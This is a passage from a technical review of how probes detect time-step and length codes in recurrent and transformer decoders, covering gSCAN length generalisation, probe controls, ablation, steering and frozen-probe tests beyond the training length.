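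This is compatible with the plot, because states within a small region can still be ordered by step. If each step moved the state by 0.01 in a fixed direction, a linear probe could recover the step by giving that direction a weight of 100, as long as the noise was smaller than the movement. The states could also move in a direction that the plot does not show, since it covers only two of the 100 dimensions. In both cases, the baseline's states would still contain a usable record of the step after step 15, so its failure would have to come from how the rest of the network responds to that record.

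But the held-out states may include very few late ones. Setzler and colleagues do not say whether they fed the decoder the correct actions or let it run freely, and when it runs freely, the baseline usually writes too few actions. If states after step 15 made up only 0.4 percent of the data, the probe could miss all of them and still score 99.54 percent overall. The result would then mainly describe the steps where the baseline works well, and the late states could still be stuck.

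The two possibilities explain the failure differently, and the overall score can't distinguish them. Setzler and colleagues do not report the score separately for steps up to 15 and for later steps. That breakdown, along with the average distance between consecutive states, would show whether the late states form an attractor in the strict sense or only a compact region. Newman and colleagues found that their SCAN decoder both tracks position and has an attractor, so a network can do both. But it can't track the step precisely while its state is stationary.

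### The updated grid as an alternative explanation

Even if only one decoder encodes the step, that may not explain why only the other extrapolates. The baseline receives only the starting grid, so it has to track how far it has gone and work out the whole of an unusually long route from that one grid. Recursive Decoding removes both requirements by updating the grid. The updated grid shows where the agent is, which makes a step count unnecessary, and it turns the rest of a long route into a task of familiar length. The missing step code could therefore be a side effect of the change that makes the decoder succeed.

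Howland and colleagues acknowledge the second effect, writing that Recursive Decoding makes the length task "trivially more straightforward". They consider the novel-direction result more significant because splitting a route into single steps doesn't obviously make that task easier.

Another network that receives the current grid at each step also extrapolates much better than the baseline. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) assigns a small GRU to each word of the command and connects the GRUs according to the command's grammatical structure. Each GRU keeps its own state across steps and passes the next GRU a map of the cells to attend to. The root GRU's state determines the next action. The table compares the network's exact match with the baseline's, in percent.

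| Actions in the correct output | Baseline, trained on up to 15 | Kuo and colleagues, trained on up to 15 | Kuo and colleagues, trained on up to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 94.98 | 92.06 | 66.11 |
| 16 | 19.32 | 89.05 | 59.93 |
| 17 | 1.71 | 85.08 | 56.14 |
| 18 or more | below 1 | 53.67 | 31.33 |

The network of Kuo and colleagues has no sudden drop at 16 actions. Better modeling of the objects on the grid does not prevent such a drop. Kuo and colleagues also retrained a graph network by Gao, Huang and Mooney that models the relations between objects. In a test with unfamiliar descriptions of yellow squares, it got 99 percent of commands right, compared with 55 percent for the baseline, but in the length test it got only 1.36 percent right.

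These results fit the explanation based on the updated grid, but they do not prove it. Kuo and colleagues' network differs from the baseline in structure as well as input, and it uses GRUs, which are worse than LSTMs at open-ended counting. Kuo and colleagues did not probe the network for the time step, so it may have lacked a step code too.

Their results also show that a figure in the later papers is wrong. Setzler and colleagues list the previous best result on the length test as 2.10 percent, which Howland and colleagues attribute to Kuo and colleagues. That figure matches the baseline's score, but the other network scored at least 53.67 percent in every length group. Recursive Decoding therefore improves on the best earlier result by at most about 31 percentage points, rather than the 82 implied by the 2.10 percent figure.

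The two decoders also differ in the variety of their training data. Recursive Decoding learns from all the intermediate grids, in which the agent has positions and headings that the starting grids lack. To test whether this variety was enough on its own, Setzler and colleagues added the intermediate grids to the baseline's training data as new starting points. This made no significant difference, but they report the control for the novel-direction task and not for length. The added examples would probably not have helped with length, because the route from an intermediate grid is always shorter than the original route. Variety is therefore a less likely explanation than the updated input, though running the same control on the length test would settle the question.

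### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The existing comparison changes the grid input and the step code together. Separating their effects would require two more decoders, one with an updated grid and a precise step code, and one with a fixed grid and no step code. The table shows what each explanation predicts for outputs beyond the training length.

| Decoder | Grid | Step readable from the state | Prediction if the step code causes failure | Prediction if the fixed grid causes failure |
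|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fixed | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Recursive Decoding | Updated | Barely | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Recursive Decoding trained to encode the step | Updated | Yes | Fails | Succeeds |
| Baseline trained to hide the step | Fixed | No | Succeeds | Fails |

Both explanations make the same predictions for the two decoders that Setzler and colleagues trained. They differ only for the new ones.

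Recursive Decoding with a step code is the easier of the two to build. During training, the decoder would also be trained to predict the current step from its state with a linear layer. The training data would still end at 15 actions. Before comparing accuracy, the researcher would have to check with a probe that the step remains readable after 15 and that the late states lie apart from the early ones, as they do in the baseline. If the decoder still got about 84 percent of the long outputs right, a precise step code would not be enough to cause the failure. If its accuracy collapsed, the explanation of Setzler and colleagues would have its first direct support.

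For the baseline without a step code, a researcher could use the adversarial training that Newman and colleagues propose for decoders trained with EOS. A second network tries to predict the step from the decoder's state, and training penalizes the decoder when the prediction is accurate. This method is harder to apply well on gSCAN because a decoder with a fixed grid needs some record of its progress. It could keep a count of the moves remaining, but that count correlates with the elapsed step, so the penalty could damage it too. The comparison would be informative only if the decoder still got about 95 percent of outputs right within the training range.

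The outcome might also lie between the two predictions. If adding a step code reduced the accuracy of Recursive Decoding from 84 to 60 percent, for example, the step code would be harmful, but something else would explain most of the 82-point gap between the original decoders.

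## What a probe score establishes

The gSCAN baseline's score of 99.54 percent shows that a probe can predict the time step from the decoder's states, but not why the probe succeeds. The probe may infer the step from other information, the states may reveal the step even before the decoder is trained, or certain tokens may indicate the step because they usually come early or late. A separate control tests each possibility. After ruling out all three, a researcher still has to change the state and observe the output to find out whether the decoder uses the step.

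### When the probe does the work

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare them to craftspeople instead, because the result depends on the probe's abilities as well as on its material. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an LSTM language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo had no reason to encode these tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define selectivity as

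$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units removed much of its advantage on the random tags, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real ones.

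This method must be changed to test a time-step probe, because SCAN has only six actions and any probe can memorise six random labels. *Probing Classifiers* notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them elsewhere. One solution is to attach the random labels to the steps, so that step 1 becomes 17, step 2 becomes 4 and so on. A linear regression on a steadily growing counter fails this task, because the labels no longer rise with the counter. An MLP probe that passes it must be able to look up each step separately, so its score on the real steps does not show that the decoder represents them in an orderly way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control to check whether probes for a different property are only recognising a state's position in the sequence.

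A high score on a control task does not always mean that the probe learned the task itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48 percent of random tags right, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested that it was selective. The paper questions the assumption that a network's states cannot contain the answers to a random task. The same objection applies to probing for the time step, because a state that records the step exactly also determines the random label assigned to that step.

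A simpler control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states. Merzouk and colleagues did this with the transformer probe for remaining length described earlier. The mean error was 66.5 tokens when they shuffled labels across answers and 67.6 when they shuffled them within each answer, compared with 34.5 for the probe trained on unshuffled labels in the same run. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) turns such comparisons into an error reduction like the one defined earlier, with the control's error in place of the constant guess's. For Merzouk and colleagues' probe, the reduction is 48 percent against the first control and 49 percent against the second. Shuffling within an answer leaves its average label unchanged, so that control could still learn to tell long answers from short ones. The real probe's advantage over it must come from tracking the position within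 an answer.

Testing with shuffled labels doesn't rule out a probe that calculates the step itself. Such a probe also needs the correct pairing of states and steps, so it would score poorly on shuffled labels, just as a simple probe does.

### What an untrained decoder reveals

A second baseline is the score the same probe gets when fitted to a copy of the decoder with random weights. If the trained decoder's score is barely higher, it is no evidence that training taught the decoder to track the step. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) found that an untrained LSTM encoder already did very well on several probing tasks, and suggested that its random recurrent matrix "provides a form of positional encoding". Similarly, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3 percent on an untrained recurrent network and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer.

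The LSTM equations can be used to estimate how well a probe could read the step from an untrained decoder. If all the decoder's weights are small and its biases are zero, every forget gate is close to $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The influence of the starting state on the cell state then halves with each token, so only 0.1 percent is left after ten. If the forget gate's bias starts at 1, a common choice, the gate is about 0.73 and 4 percent is left. As with the drift described earlier, a probe should therefore recognise the first few steps easily and the later ones badly. The untrained copy has to start from the same settings as the trained decoder did and receive the correct output tokens, since it might otherwise repeat one token forever.

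Similar scores for the trained and untrained networks don't prove that training changed nothing. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained one. Similarly, a trained decoder might have an exact counter where the untrained one has only a fading trace of its start, but on outputs of five tokens, a probe might predict the time step equally well from either.

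### Steps that the tokens give away

A representation computed without recurrence can still contain information about length. When Adi and colleagues averaged the word vectors of a sentence, their classifier picked the right length range 45 to 65 percent of the time, against a baseline of about 20 percent. They had not expected the average to encode length.

Tokens can also indicate the time step. Suppose every output in a small dataset is LTURN LTURN WALK WALK WALK, the correct answer to "turn left twice and walk thrice". At each step the decoder receives the previous token, and a baseline given only that token can do no better than predict the average step at which the decoder receives it.

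| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token received | start symbol | LTURN | LTURN | WALK | WALK |
| Token-only guess | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The squared errors of these guesses add up to 1, while those of always guessing the mean step, 3, add up to 10. The token-only baseline therefore has an R-squared of 0.90 without any counting. A probe of the hidden state with an R-squared of 0.95 looks excellent, but most of its score could come from recognising the token. The share of the remaining variance that it explains is

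$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2_{\text{probe}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{token}}} = 1 - \frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.5$$

The within-type score is the probe's R-squared, computed separately for each token type and then averaged over the types. It measures how well the probe distinguishes step 2 from step 3 and step 4 from step 5, where the token doesn't indicate which step it is.

Some datasets allow this test directly. In the earlier gSCAN example of eleven walks in a row, the previous token stays the same after the first step, so a probe that distinguishes the later steps must be using something the state has built up. In bracket languages, the fairest comparison is between states with the same brackets open, because the depth also limits which steps are possible. A stricter baseline could use the last two or three tokens, but not all of them, because then it could count them.

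Shuffling can serve the same purpose if the researcher exchanges step labels only among states that received the same token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* controls for position rather than the token, by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control.

Merzouk and colleagues also fitted a probe to a transformer's input vectors, before any layer had processed them. It did far worse than the full probe, so the current token alone cannot explain their result. Another of their findings is less secure. When the model wrote "Wait", usually to correct itself, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average, while at other tokens in similar positions it fell by 0.7. The model's state may reflect the extra work ahead, but the probe may also have learned that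 "Wait" tends to come long before the end. Comparing the 55 "Wait" cases with each other could help decide between these explanations, since only the first predicts larger jumps where more text follows.

### What a low score means

When a probe does badly, the state may still encode the time step in a form the probe cannot read, like the repeating codes described earlier. The time step may also be encoded in another layer or, for an LSTM, in the cell state instead of the hidden state.

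A transformer experiment provides a striking example of a misleading low score. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, trained MLP probes to predict the time step while language models shortened sentences. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, with no length given in the prompt, the probes had the following scores:

| Vector in the first layer | R-squared |
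|---|---|
| Output of the attention step | 0.94 |
| The same output added to the layer's input | 0.00 |
| Output of the feed-forward step | 0.84 |

The network computes the third vector from the second alone, so the second must contain the information about the step, even though the probe found none there. The probe may have missed it because of the vector's scale. The network normalises this vector before using it, but the probe may have received it unnormalised.

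A probe can also be undertrained because the entry that carries the step has a small scale. Plain gradient descent learns the weight for an entry at a speed proportional to the entry's variance. The slowly rising entry in the earlier PCA example has a variance of about 0.02, so the probe needs about 50 times as long to learn its weight as it would for an entry with a variance of 1. If training stops too early, the probe misses the step. The exact least-squares solution avoids this problem for linear probes. For an MLP probe, a researcher can add an artificial step code of known size to the states and check whether the probe finds it.

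A simple probe is best for showing that a decoder encodes the time step, but not for showing that the step is absent. *Probing Classifiers* cites the argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a state contains.

### Removing the step code

Networks can encode information they don't need. The LSTMs that Suzgun and colleagues trained on bracket sequences sometimes counted the input's length, although their task did not require it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered a linguistic property about equally well from models whose task depended on it and models whose task did not.

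Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore tested use by removing information and measuring the damage. For a linear probe with weights $w$, they remove the part of the state that the probe reads:

$$s' = s - \frac{w \cdot s}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Since $w \cdot s'$ is zero, the probe now gives the same answer for every state. They then fit another probe to what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than a constant guess. Removing directions can harm a network regardless of what those directions encode, so they also remove an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table shows three of their results, in percent, for BERT, a transformer that predicts words from context.

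| | Part of speech | Grammatical relation | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 89.5 | 76.0 | 85.1 |
| Most common answer | 13.2 | 11.4 | 59.3 |
| Number of directions removed | 585 | 738 | 36 |
| Word prediction, intact | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| After removing the property | 12.3 | 7.1 | 94.2 |
| After removing random directions | 56.5 | 12.3 | 93.8 |

The probe detected phrase starts easily, but removing that information did not harm BERT's prediction of visible words. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the removal lowered its accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, so the effect depends partly on the task. For grammatical relations, removing information at random did nearly as much damage as removing the property. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the removal harmed word prediction.

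In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the true property back to the network as extra input and retrained the output layer. For parts of speech, word prediction recovered to 92.7 percent, so the loss of that property accounts for most of the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8 percent, which means the removal had also destroyed other information.

Applying this method to a recurrent decoder takes more care. The researcher has to remove the code at every step, because the recurrence could otherwise rebuild it from another part of the state. In an LSTM, the researcher has to remove it from both the cell state and the hidden state. Removing a number also means setting it to a fixed value. Suppose a counter in the cell state rises by 0.1 per token and triggers EOS at 2.2. Setting it to 0 fixes the count at the start of the sequence, while setting it to its average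 of 1.15 fixes the count between steps 11 and 12. In both cases, a decoder that relies on the counter should write past the correct end, and one that ignores it should stop as usual.

The closest experiment on recurrent networks concerns the encoder. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked the 500 neurons in the top encoder layer of LSTM translation systems by how well they matched neurons in other, separately trained systems. In one of these rankings, the word's position in the sentence explained 63 to 92 percent of the variance of eight of the top ten neurons. Setting the top 50 neurons to zero lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. But the top 50 also include neurons that respond to particular words, so the drop does not show how much the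 system depends on position. Bau and colleagues also altered single neurons to control the translation's tense, and changed past to present in 67 percent of cases. They did not try to control position.

### Adding to the step code

Instead of removing the code, a researcher can change its value. If a decoder stops when its count of written tokens reaches a certain level, adding three steps to the count should make it stop three tokens early. For a linear probe, the smallest change to the state that raises the reading by $k$ steps is

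$$\Delta s = \frac{k}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Moving the state along the probe's weights may not reproduce the change the network makes from one step to the next. Suppose one entry of the state is $0.1t$ plus a random disturbance, and a second entry is the disturbance alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first and multiplies by 10, so its weights are 10 and −10. Raising the probe's reading by one step along these weights adds 0.05 to the first entry and subtracts 0.05 from the second, whereas a real step, on average, adds 0.1 to the first and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the average difference between consecutive states instead avoids this mismatch.

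In recurrent networks, such changes have affected properties other than the time step. *Probing Classifiers* describes how Giulianelli and colleagues used their probes for grammatical number to correct the states of an LSTM language model. This had little effect on ordinary text but improved the model's performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) showed that adding a vector to the recurrent state can also steer the output of Mamba and RWKV models. In one example, they changed an RWKV model's state once, just before its reply, and it wrote a story in French instead of English. A single change can affect a whole output because the state carries it forward.

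The direct evidence on length comes from transformers. Merzouk and colleagues added multiples of their probe's direction to the states of Llama-3.1-8B at every token while it solved school mathematics problems. At layer 24, the average answer length fell from 227 tokens to 155 with the most negative multiple in their chosen range, and rose to 283 with the most positive. The effect was erratic at the two other layers they tried. A moderate positive multiple shortened the answers at layer 8 but made 67 percent of them run to the 1,024-token limit at layer 16. They chose layer 24 and the range of multiples after seeing these results, and did not test random directions. They conclude that the direction can control length, but not that the model uses it in normal operation.

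Moon and colleagues compared the units that best and worst predicted the time step in the second layer's attention output of Llama-2-13B, multiplying their values by factors from −10 to 10. In one example, multiplying the ten best predictors by −10 lengthened a summary from 7 words to 19, and multiplying them by 10 shortened it to 6. Applying the same factors to the ten worst predictors did not change the summary. This is better evidence that the effect is specific to units that predict the step well, although scaling the worst predictors may also disturb the network less if their values are smaller.

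In models with grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share some of their computations, scaling the best units controlled length effectively only after Moon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on summaries. Llama-3-8B has this design, and probes of its second layer still reached an R-squared of 0.97 to 0.98, so a nearly perfect score did not predict whether scaling would work.

### Swapping counts between runs

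The most precise test replaces the count in one run with the count from another. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) ran this test on GRUs and LSTMs in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks read 1 to 20 tokens, followed by a trigger token. They then had to write as many response tokens as they had read before the trigger, followed by EOS.

Copying the whole state would prove nothing here, because it always brings the other run's behaviour with it. Grant and colleagues therefore learn a rotation $Q$ that gathers the count into a few coordinates, and swap only those:

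$$h^{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q\,h^{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{source}}\big)$$

The matrix $D$ has ones on its diagonal for the swapped coordinates and zeros everywhere else. If the target run has six tokens left to write and the source run has two, the network should write two more tokens after the swap and then stop. A trial counts as a success only if every remaining token is correct. For the LSTMs, the search covered the hidden and cell states together.

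When the input tokens differed from the response tokens, the swaps worked best for a single count that rises during reading and falls during writing, as in the copying LSTM of Shi and colleagues. They worked less well when the counts were large or when the two counts being swapped were far apart. Choosing neurons because they looked like counters worked poorly. In an LSTM with 20 units, two neurons followed the count closely, but copying both produced the right behaviour in only 39.9 percent of trials. Using a single learned direction in a 20-unit LSTM raised this to 82.6 percent.

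Even a successful swap may not show how the network stores its count. When the networks read and wrote the same token, rotations worked relatively poorly on the GRUs. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, and success rose above 95 percent. But success was just as high when they assumed two separate counts, one for tokens read and one for tokens written. The number remaining is the difference between these two counts, so a linear map can construct either version from the other.

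These swaps and Dräger's experiments are the best evidence that recurrent networks use a length code. In both, the networks used the number of tokens remaining, which their tasks required them to track. Neither shows that a decoder uses the number of tokens already written, the quantity Setzler and colleagues probed for.

### What each result supports

The following list runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

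1. A probe scores high on new sequences. The step is decodable by that kind of probe.
2. Several kinds of probe score low on every layer and on both LSTM vectors, but find an artificial code added to the same states. The decoder probably has no step code of the forms they can read.
3. A probe clearly beats the shuffled-label, token-only and untrained baselines. Training has made the step easier to read, and the latest token does not account for it.
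4. Adding to the code changes the output length, and random changes of the same size do not. The decoder can respond to the code, but may not rely on it in normal operation.
5. Fixing the code at one value does more damage than fixing random directions, and supplying the true step repairs it. The decoder relies on the step.
6. Swapping the code between two runs produces exactly the output that the new value predicts. That part of the state carries the count that controls the output, at least over the range tested.
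7. Past the training length, replacing the code with a value from within the training range restores correct output. The unfamiliar step code causes the failure.

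## Running a position probe beyond the training length

A frozen-probe test shows whether a decoder's code for the time step continues in the same form past the training length, where the decoder tends to fail. A probe score averaged over all steps can't show this. For the test, the researcher fits the probe only on steps within the training length, then applies it to later steps without changing its weights.

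### The test and its controls

Least squares fits a linear probe's weights $\hat w$ and bias $\hat b$ to the steps up to the training length $L$. The probe's reading at any later step $t$ is $\hat t = \hat w \cdot s_t + \hat b$.

An experimenter can obtain late states by blocking EOS or by feeding the decoder the correct tokens. The early states should come from the same method, since otherwise the change of method could cause a jump in the probe's readings at step $L$.

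Long outputs also come from different tasks than short ones. In gSCAN, a 30-action output usually means a longer route than any in training. The researcher should therefore score the frozen probe on the first 15 steps of these outputs as well. If the readings are already wrong at step 10, the cause is probably the unfamiliar route rather than the step number.

### Three possible results

Suppose that a decoder's training outputs had at most 15 tokens. The table shows invented readings for three such decoders.

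| True step | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading keeps rising | 5.1 | 9.8 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.6 | 40.5 |
| Reading levels off | 5.0 | 10.1 | 14.8 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| Reading wanders | 4.9 | 10.2 | 15.1 | 11.4 | 23.8 | 6.3 |

Up to step 15, all three probes are off by less than 0.2 steps on average. Over the three later steps, their mean errors are 0.4, 12.6 and 16.2. The last two probes have fairly similar errors, but their readings follow quite different patterns, so a researcher should plot the readings against the true step as well as average the errors.

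If the reading keeps rising, the state is still moving in the direction that recorded the step during training, so it can't be stuck in an attractor. For the gSCAN baseline, this would support Setzler and colleagues' claim that the decoder keeps encoding the step, but would be evidence against their suggestion that an attractor traps its late states. The decoder may still fail, because the rest of the network never processed a count of 30 during training. But a rising reading doesn't imply failure, since the counter of the copying LSTM described earlier also reached new values and still worked. In this case, it makes sense to investigate how the network responds to the code.

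If the probe's reading levels off, the decoder's state may have stopped moving, as in the length attractors of Newman and colleagues. The distance between consecutive states would then be close to zero. A counter whose steps shrink as the count grows would give similar readings, but the state would still move a little at each step.

El-Naggar and colleagues found signs of such a dependence in their trained bracket counters, though they didn't use probes. They tested the networks on strings of 2,000 brackets, in which runs of opening brackets alternated with equally long runs of closing brackets. Both LSTMs and GRUs did better when the runs were short, so performance depended on how high the count went and not only on the number of tokens. In the GRUs, closing brackets had a relatively large effect when the count was high, and the networks failed soon after a long run of closing brackets began.

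If the reading wanders, the probe's direction no longer tracks the step, but the errors may still have a pattern. Take the circular path from the attention example, with 15 degrees per step, and suppose that it keeps going round past the training length. A linear probe fitted on steps 1 to 15 gives

$$\hat t = 8 + 5.5 \sin\big(15° (t - 8)\big)$$

Within the training range, this probe has an R-squared of 0.96. It predicts 8 at step 20, 2.5 at step 26, and 8 again at step 32. A regular wave like this indicates a code that repeats every 24 steps. Irregular predictions would suggest that the state has left the path it follows within the training range.

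### When the probe is at fault

A frozen probe can fail even if the decoder counts perfectly. Suppose one entry of an LSTM's cell state grows by exactly 0.1 per step and its output gate is fully open, so the hidden state contains $\tanh(0.1t)$. A linear probe of this hidden entry, fitted on steps 1 to 15, has an R-squared of 0.95. It predicts 14.6 at step 30 and cannot exceed 14.7 at any step. A probe of the cell state would predict 30 at step 30. The hidden state, from which the decoder scores its tokens, does level off, but this doesn't show that the count has been lost.

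Another problem arises when several entries rise together during training. Say that two entries both grow by 0.1 per step, with equally small amounts of noise, until the second one stops at 1.5. The early steps give the probe no reason to prefer either entry, so it gives each a weight of about 5. At step 30 it reads

$$5 \times 3.0 + 5 \times 1.5 = 22.5$$

even though ten times the first entry would give the correct answer. Only late steps could teach the probe to ignore the second entry.

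An MLP probe adds uncertainty because its predictions for later steps depend partly on its activation function. If its hidden units use tanh, its output is bounded, so its prediction may level off while the count in the state continues. With ReLU units, $\max(0, a)$, the prediction eventually follows a straight line, whether or not the state's encoding of the time step does. Either probe can fit the early steps almost perfectly, so a good fit there doesn't show which will work on later steps. A classification probe can't be tested this way because it has no classes for the later steps.

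A linear probe can also fail because a network stores information in a form the probe cannot read. When the sequence-copying GRUs of Csordás and colleagues received their previous token as input, a linear probe decoded 99 percent of the stored sequences in networks with 1,024 units but only 1 percent in networks with 48 units, although the smaller networks stored the sequences too. A decoder could conceivably change the form of its step code after the training length, so that a frozen probe fails even though the decoder still encodes the step.

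The simplest check is to fit a second probe of the same type on both early and late steps. If the second probe succeeds where the frozen probe fails, the late states still encode the time step, but the frozen probe's weights no longer decode it.

### What a probe fitted on late steps can tell

Including late steps in the data used to fit a probe makes the test much easier, because late states then only have to differ from one another in some consistent way. Almost any state that keeps changing meets this condition, including one that merely drifts.

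*Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lin, Huang and Richards, 2023) looks for two types of unit in the 128-unit recurrent layer of networks that choose actions to earn rewards. A time cell's average activity carries significant information about elapsed time, while a ramping cell's activity rises or falls roughly in a straight line. Before training, almost all units qualified as time cells and none as ramping cells, so states can differ over time without any learned counting. Training produced ramping cells, and more of them when the task required comparing two durations than when it required only remembering a stimulus. A frozen linear probe could follow a steady ramp to later steps, at least until the ramp reached a limit.

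The gSCAN baseline's 99.54 percent could come from either kind of test, because Setzler and colleagues don't say which steps they fitted the probe on. No one appears to have published a frozen test of a time-step probe on a recurrent decoder, although the literature on Mamba-type models may contain one.

Dräger ran similar experiments but measured the number of steps remaining instead of the position. For the tanh networks, Dräger subtracted the average state for each output symbol and then predicted this number from just two principal components. Across the five networks, the R-squared on new sequences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These sequences required two to four copies of the input, as in training, so the test did not go beyond the training length.

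For the linear state space models, Dräger's successful change from three copies to five went beyond the network's training. But Dräger had fitted the direction on targets of one, two and five copies, so the fit had already included five. Targets of four copies, which the fit left out, worked for every sequence in every model. Targets of six copies, which were outside both the network's training and the fit, failed. Either the direction or the network may have caused that failure. Fitting a new direction with six copies among its targets would help to tell which.

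### Position readings in transformers

The fullest frozen-probe test used transformers, which have no recurrent state. They compute a vector for every token in every layer and use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. They can learn to infer a token's position even without explicit position information. According to *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), *SWAN* (Puvvada and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could recover positions from transformers without explicit position information within the training length, but lost accuracy beyond it.

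Hu and colleagues compared position readings with the ability to retrieve information from long texts. They trained models with 345 million parameters and 16 layers on sequences of 8,192 tokens (8K). In the main comparison, each token attends to the latest 512 tokens and 32 selected chunks of earlier text. Three versions of the model differ in how they encode position. One has no explicit encoding. The T5 version adds a learned bias to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens. The HoPE version rotates parts of the vectors by angles that depend on position, using only the faster rotations.

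For each layer, Hu and colleagues fitted an MLP probe with 64 hidden units to predict the token's position. Their decodability score averages the error reduction over the layers:

$$D = \frac{100}{16} \sum_{\ell=0}^{15} \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{MAE}_\ell}{2016}\right)$$

The probes were fitted on positions 128 to 8,191. Always guessing the middle of that range gives a mean error of 2,016 tokens, a quarter of the range's width. A score of 100 would mean perfect readings in every layer, and 0 would mean no improvement over that constant guess.

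The table gives this score after 10,000 and 30,000 training updates, along with the final models' average percent accuracy on three retrieval tasks with texts of 8K to 512K tokens.

| Position encoding | D at 10,000 | D at 30,000 | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.29 | 47.48 | 89 | 67 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| T5 | 33.42 | 36.72 | 92 | 88 | 82 | 65 | 63 |
| HoPE | 14.28 | 14.91 | 88 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 81 |

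Even the highest score corresponds to an average error of about 1,059 tokens, so the readings are far coarser than the step readings from the gSCAN baseline, although some layers do better than the average.

As training continued, the retrieval accuracy of the model without an encoding rose from 82.3 to 88.7 percent at 8K, within the training length, but fell from 42.0 to 1.0 percent at 128K, beyond it. The decodability of position rose by 7.19 points. Hu and colleagues consider this consistent with positional overfitting, in which a model learns to depend on positions in a way that works only within the training length. Comparing two checkpoints of one model can't show that the position code caused the decline, because everything else in the network was changing too.

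For the frozen test, Hu and colleagues fitted the probes within 8K and applied them to new sequences of 32K tokens. In the version without an encoding and in the T5 version, probes of the middle layers kept a low error up to about 16K, after which the error grew towards 32K. The position code therefore continued for roughly another training length in both versions, but only the T5 version still retrieved well at 32K. The length up to which the probes could read position did not predict the length up to which retrieval worked. The HoPE version adds little to this comparison because its position was hard to read even within 8K.

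Hu and colleagues also report that configurations with higher decodability rank the relevant text worse at 64K. But they base this on three configurations, which have six possible orders, so a perfect match in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in six. The T5 version also fits the pattern only loosely. Its decodability is closer to that of the version without an encoding, but its retrieval at 128K is much closer to HoPE's.

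Low decodability isn't enough for extrapolation either. With ordinary attention to all earlier tokens, position was again harder to decode with HoPE than without a position encoding, yet the HoPE model's average retrieval accuracy fell from 84 percent at 8K tokens to 28 percent at 32K. One reason is that attention is spread over more tokens in a longer text. Hu and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy at 32K on two of the three tasks by sharpening attention at long distances, without retraining. A recurrent decoder without attention doesn't have this problem, since its state stays the same size, so these results can't show what a step code does in an LSTM.

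### Carrying over the content

Past the training length, correct output depends more on whether the state still tracks content than on whether it still tracks position. A bracket network can lose all information about the step number and still close each bracket correctly, as long as its state records which brackets are open.

In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen test of this kind on recurrent networks. Their strings use 30 bracket types with at most five brackets open at once, and training strings have at most 40 brackets. After each bracket, the network must output the closing bracket that matches the most recent one still open. The proposed network updates its state five times per bracket with the same weights and carries it to the next bracket without resetting it. It remains correct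 on about 80 percent of tokens for strings of up to 100,000 brackets.

Takashiro and colleagues fitted linear probes on strings of 10 to 40 brackets, with a separate output for each position in the stack of open brackets. They then applied the frozen probes to strings of 2,560 brackets, 64 times the maximum training length. Guessing would be right 1 time in 30. In the proposed network, the probes could still read all five open brackets. In the comparison networks, they mostly recovered only the latest open bracket, or were less accurate for brackets opened earlier.

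The deeper brackets are more informative here than the latest open one. The latest open bracket determines the current answer, so it has to be readable from the state. The other four matter only after the brackets inside them have closed. Being able to read them too shows that the network still stores the information required for later answers, in the same form as on short strings.
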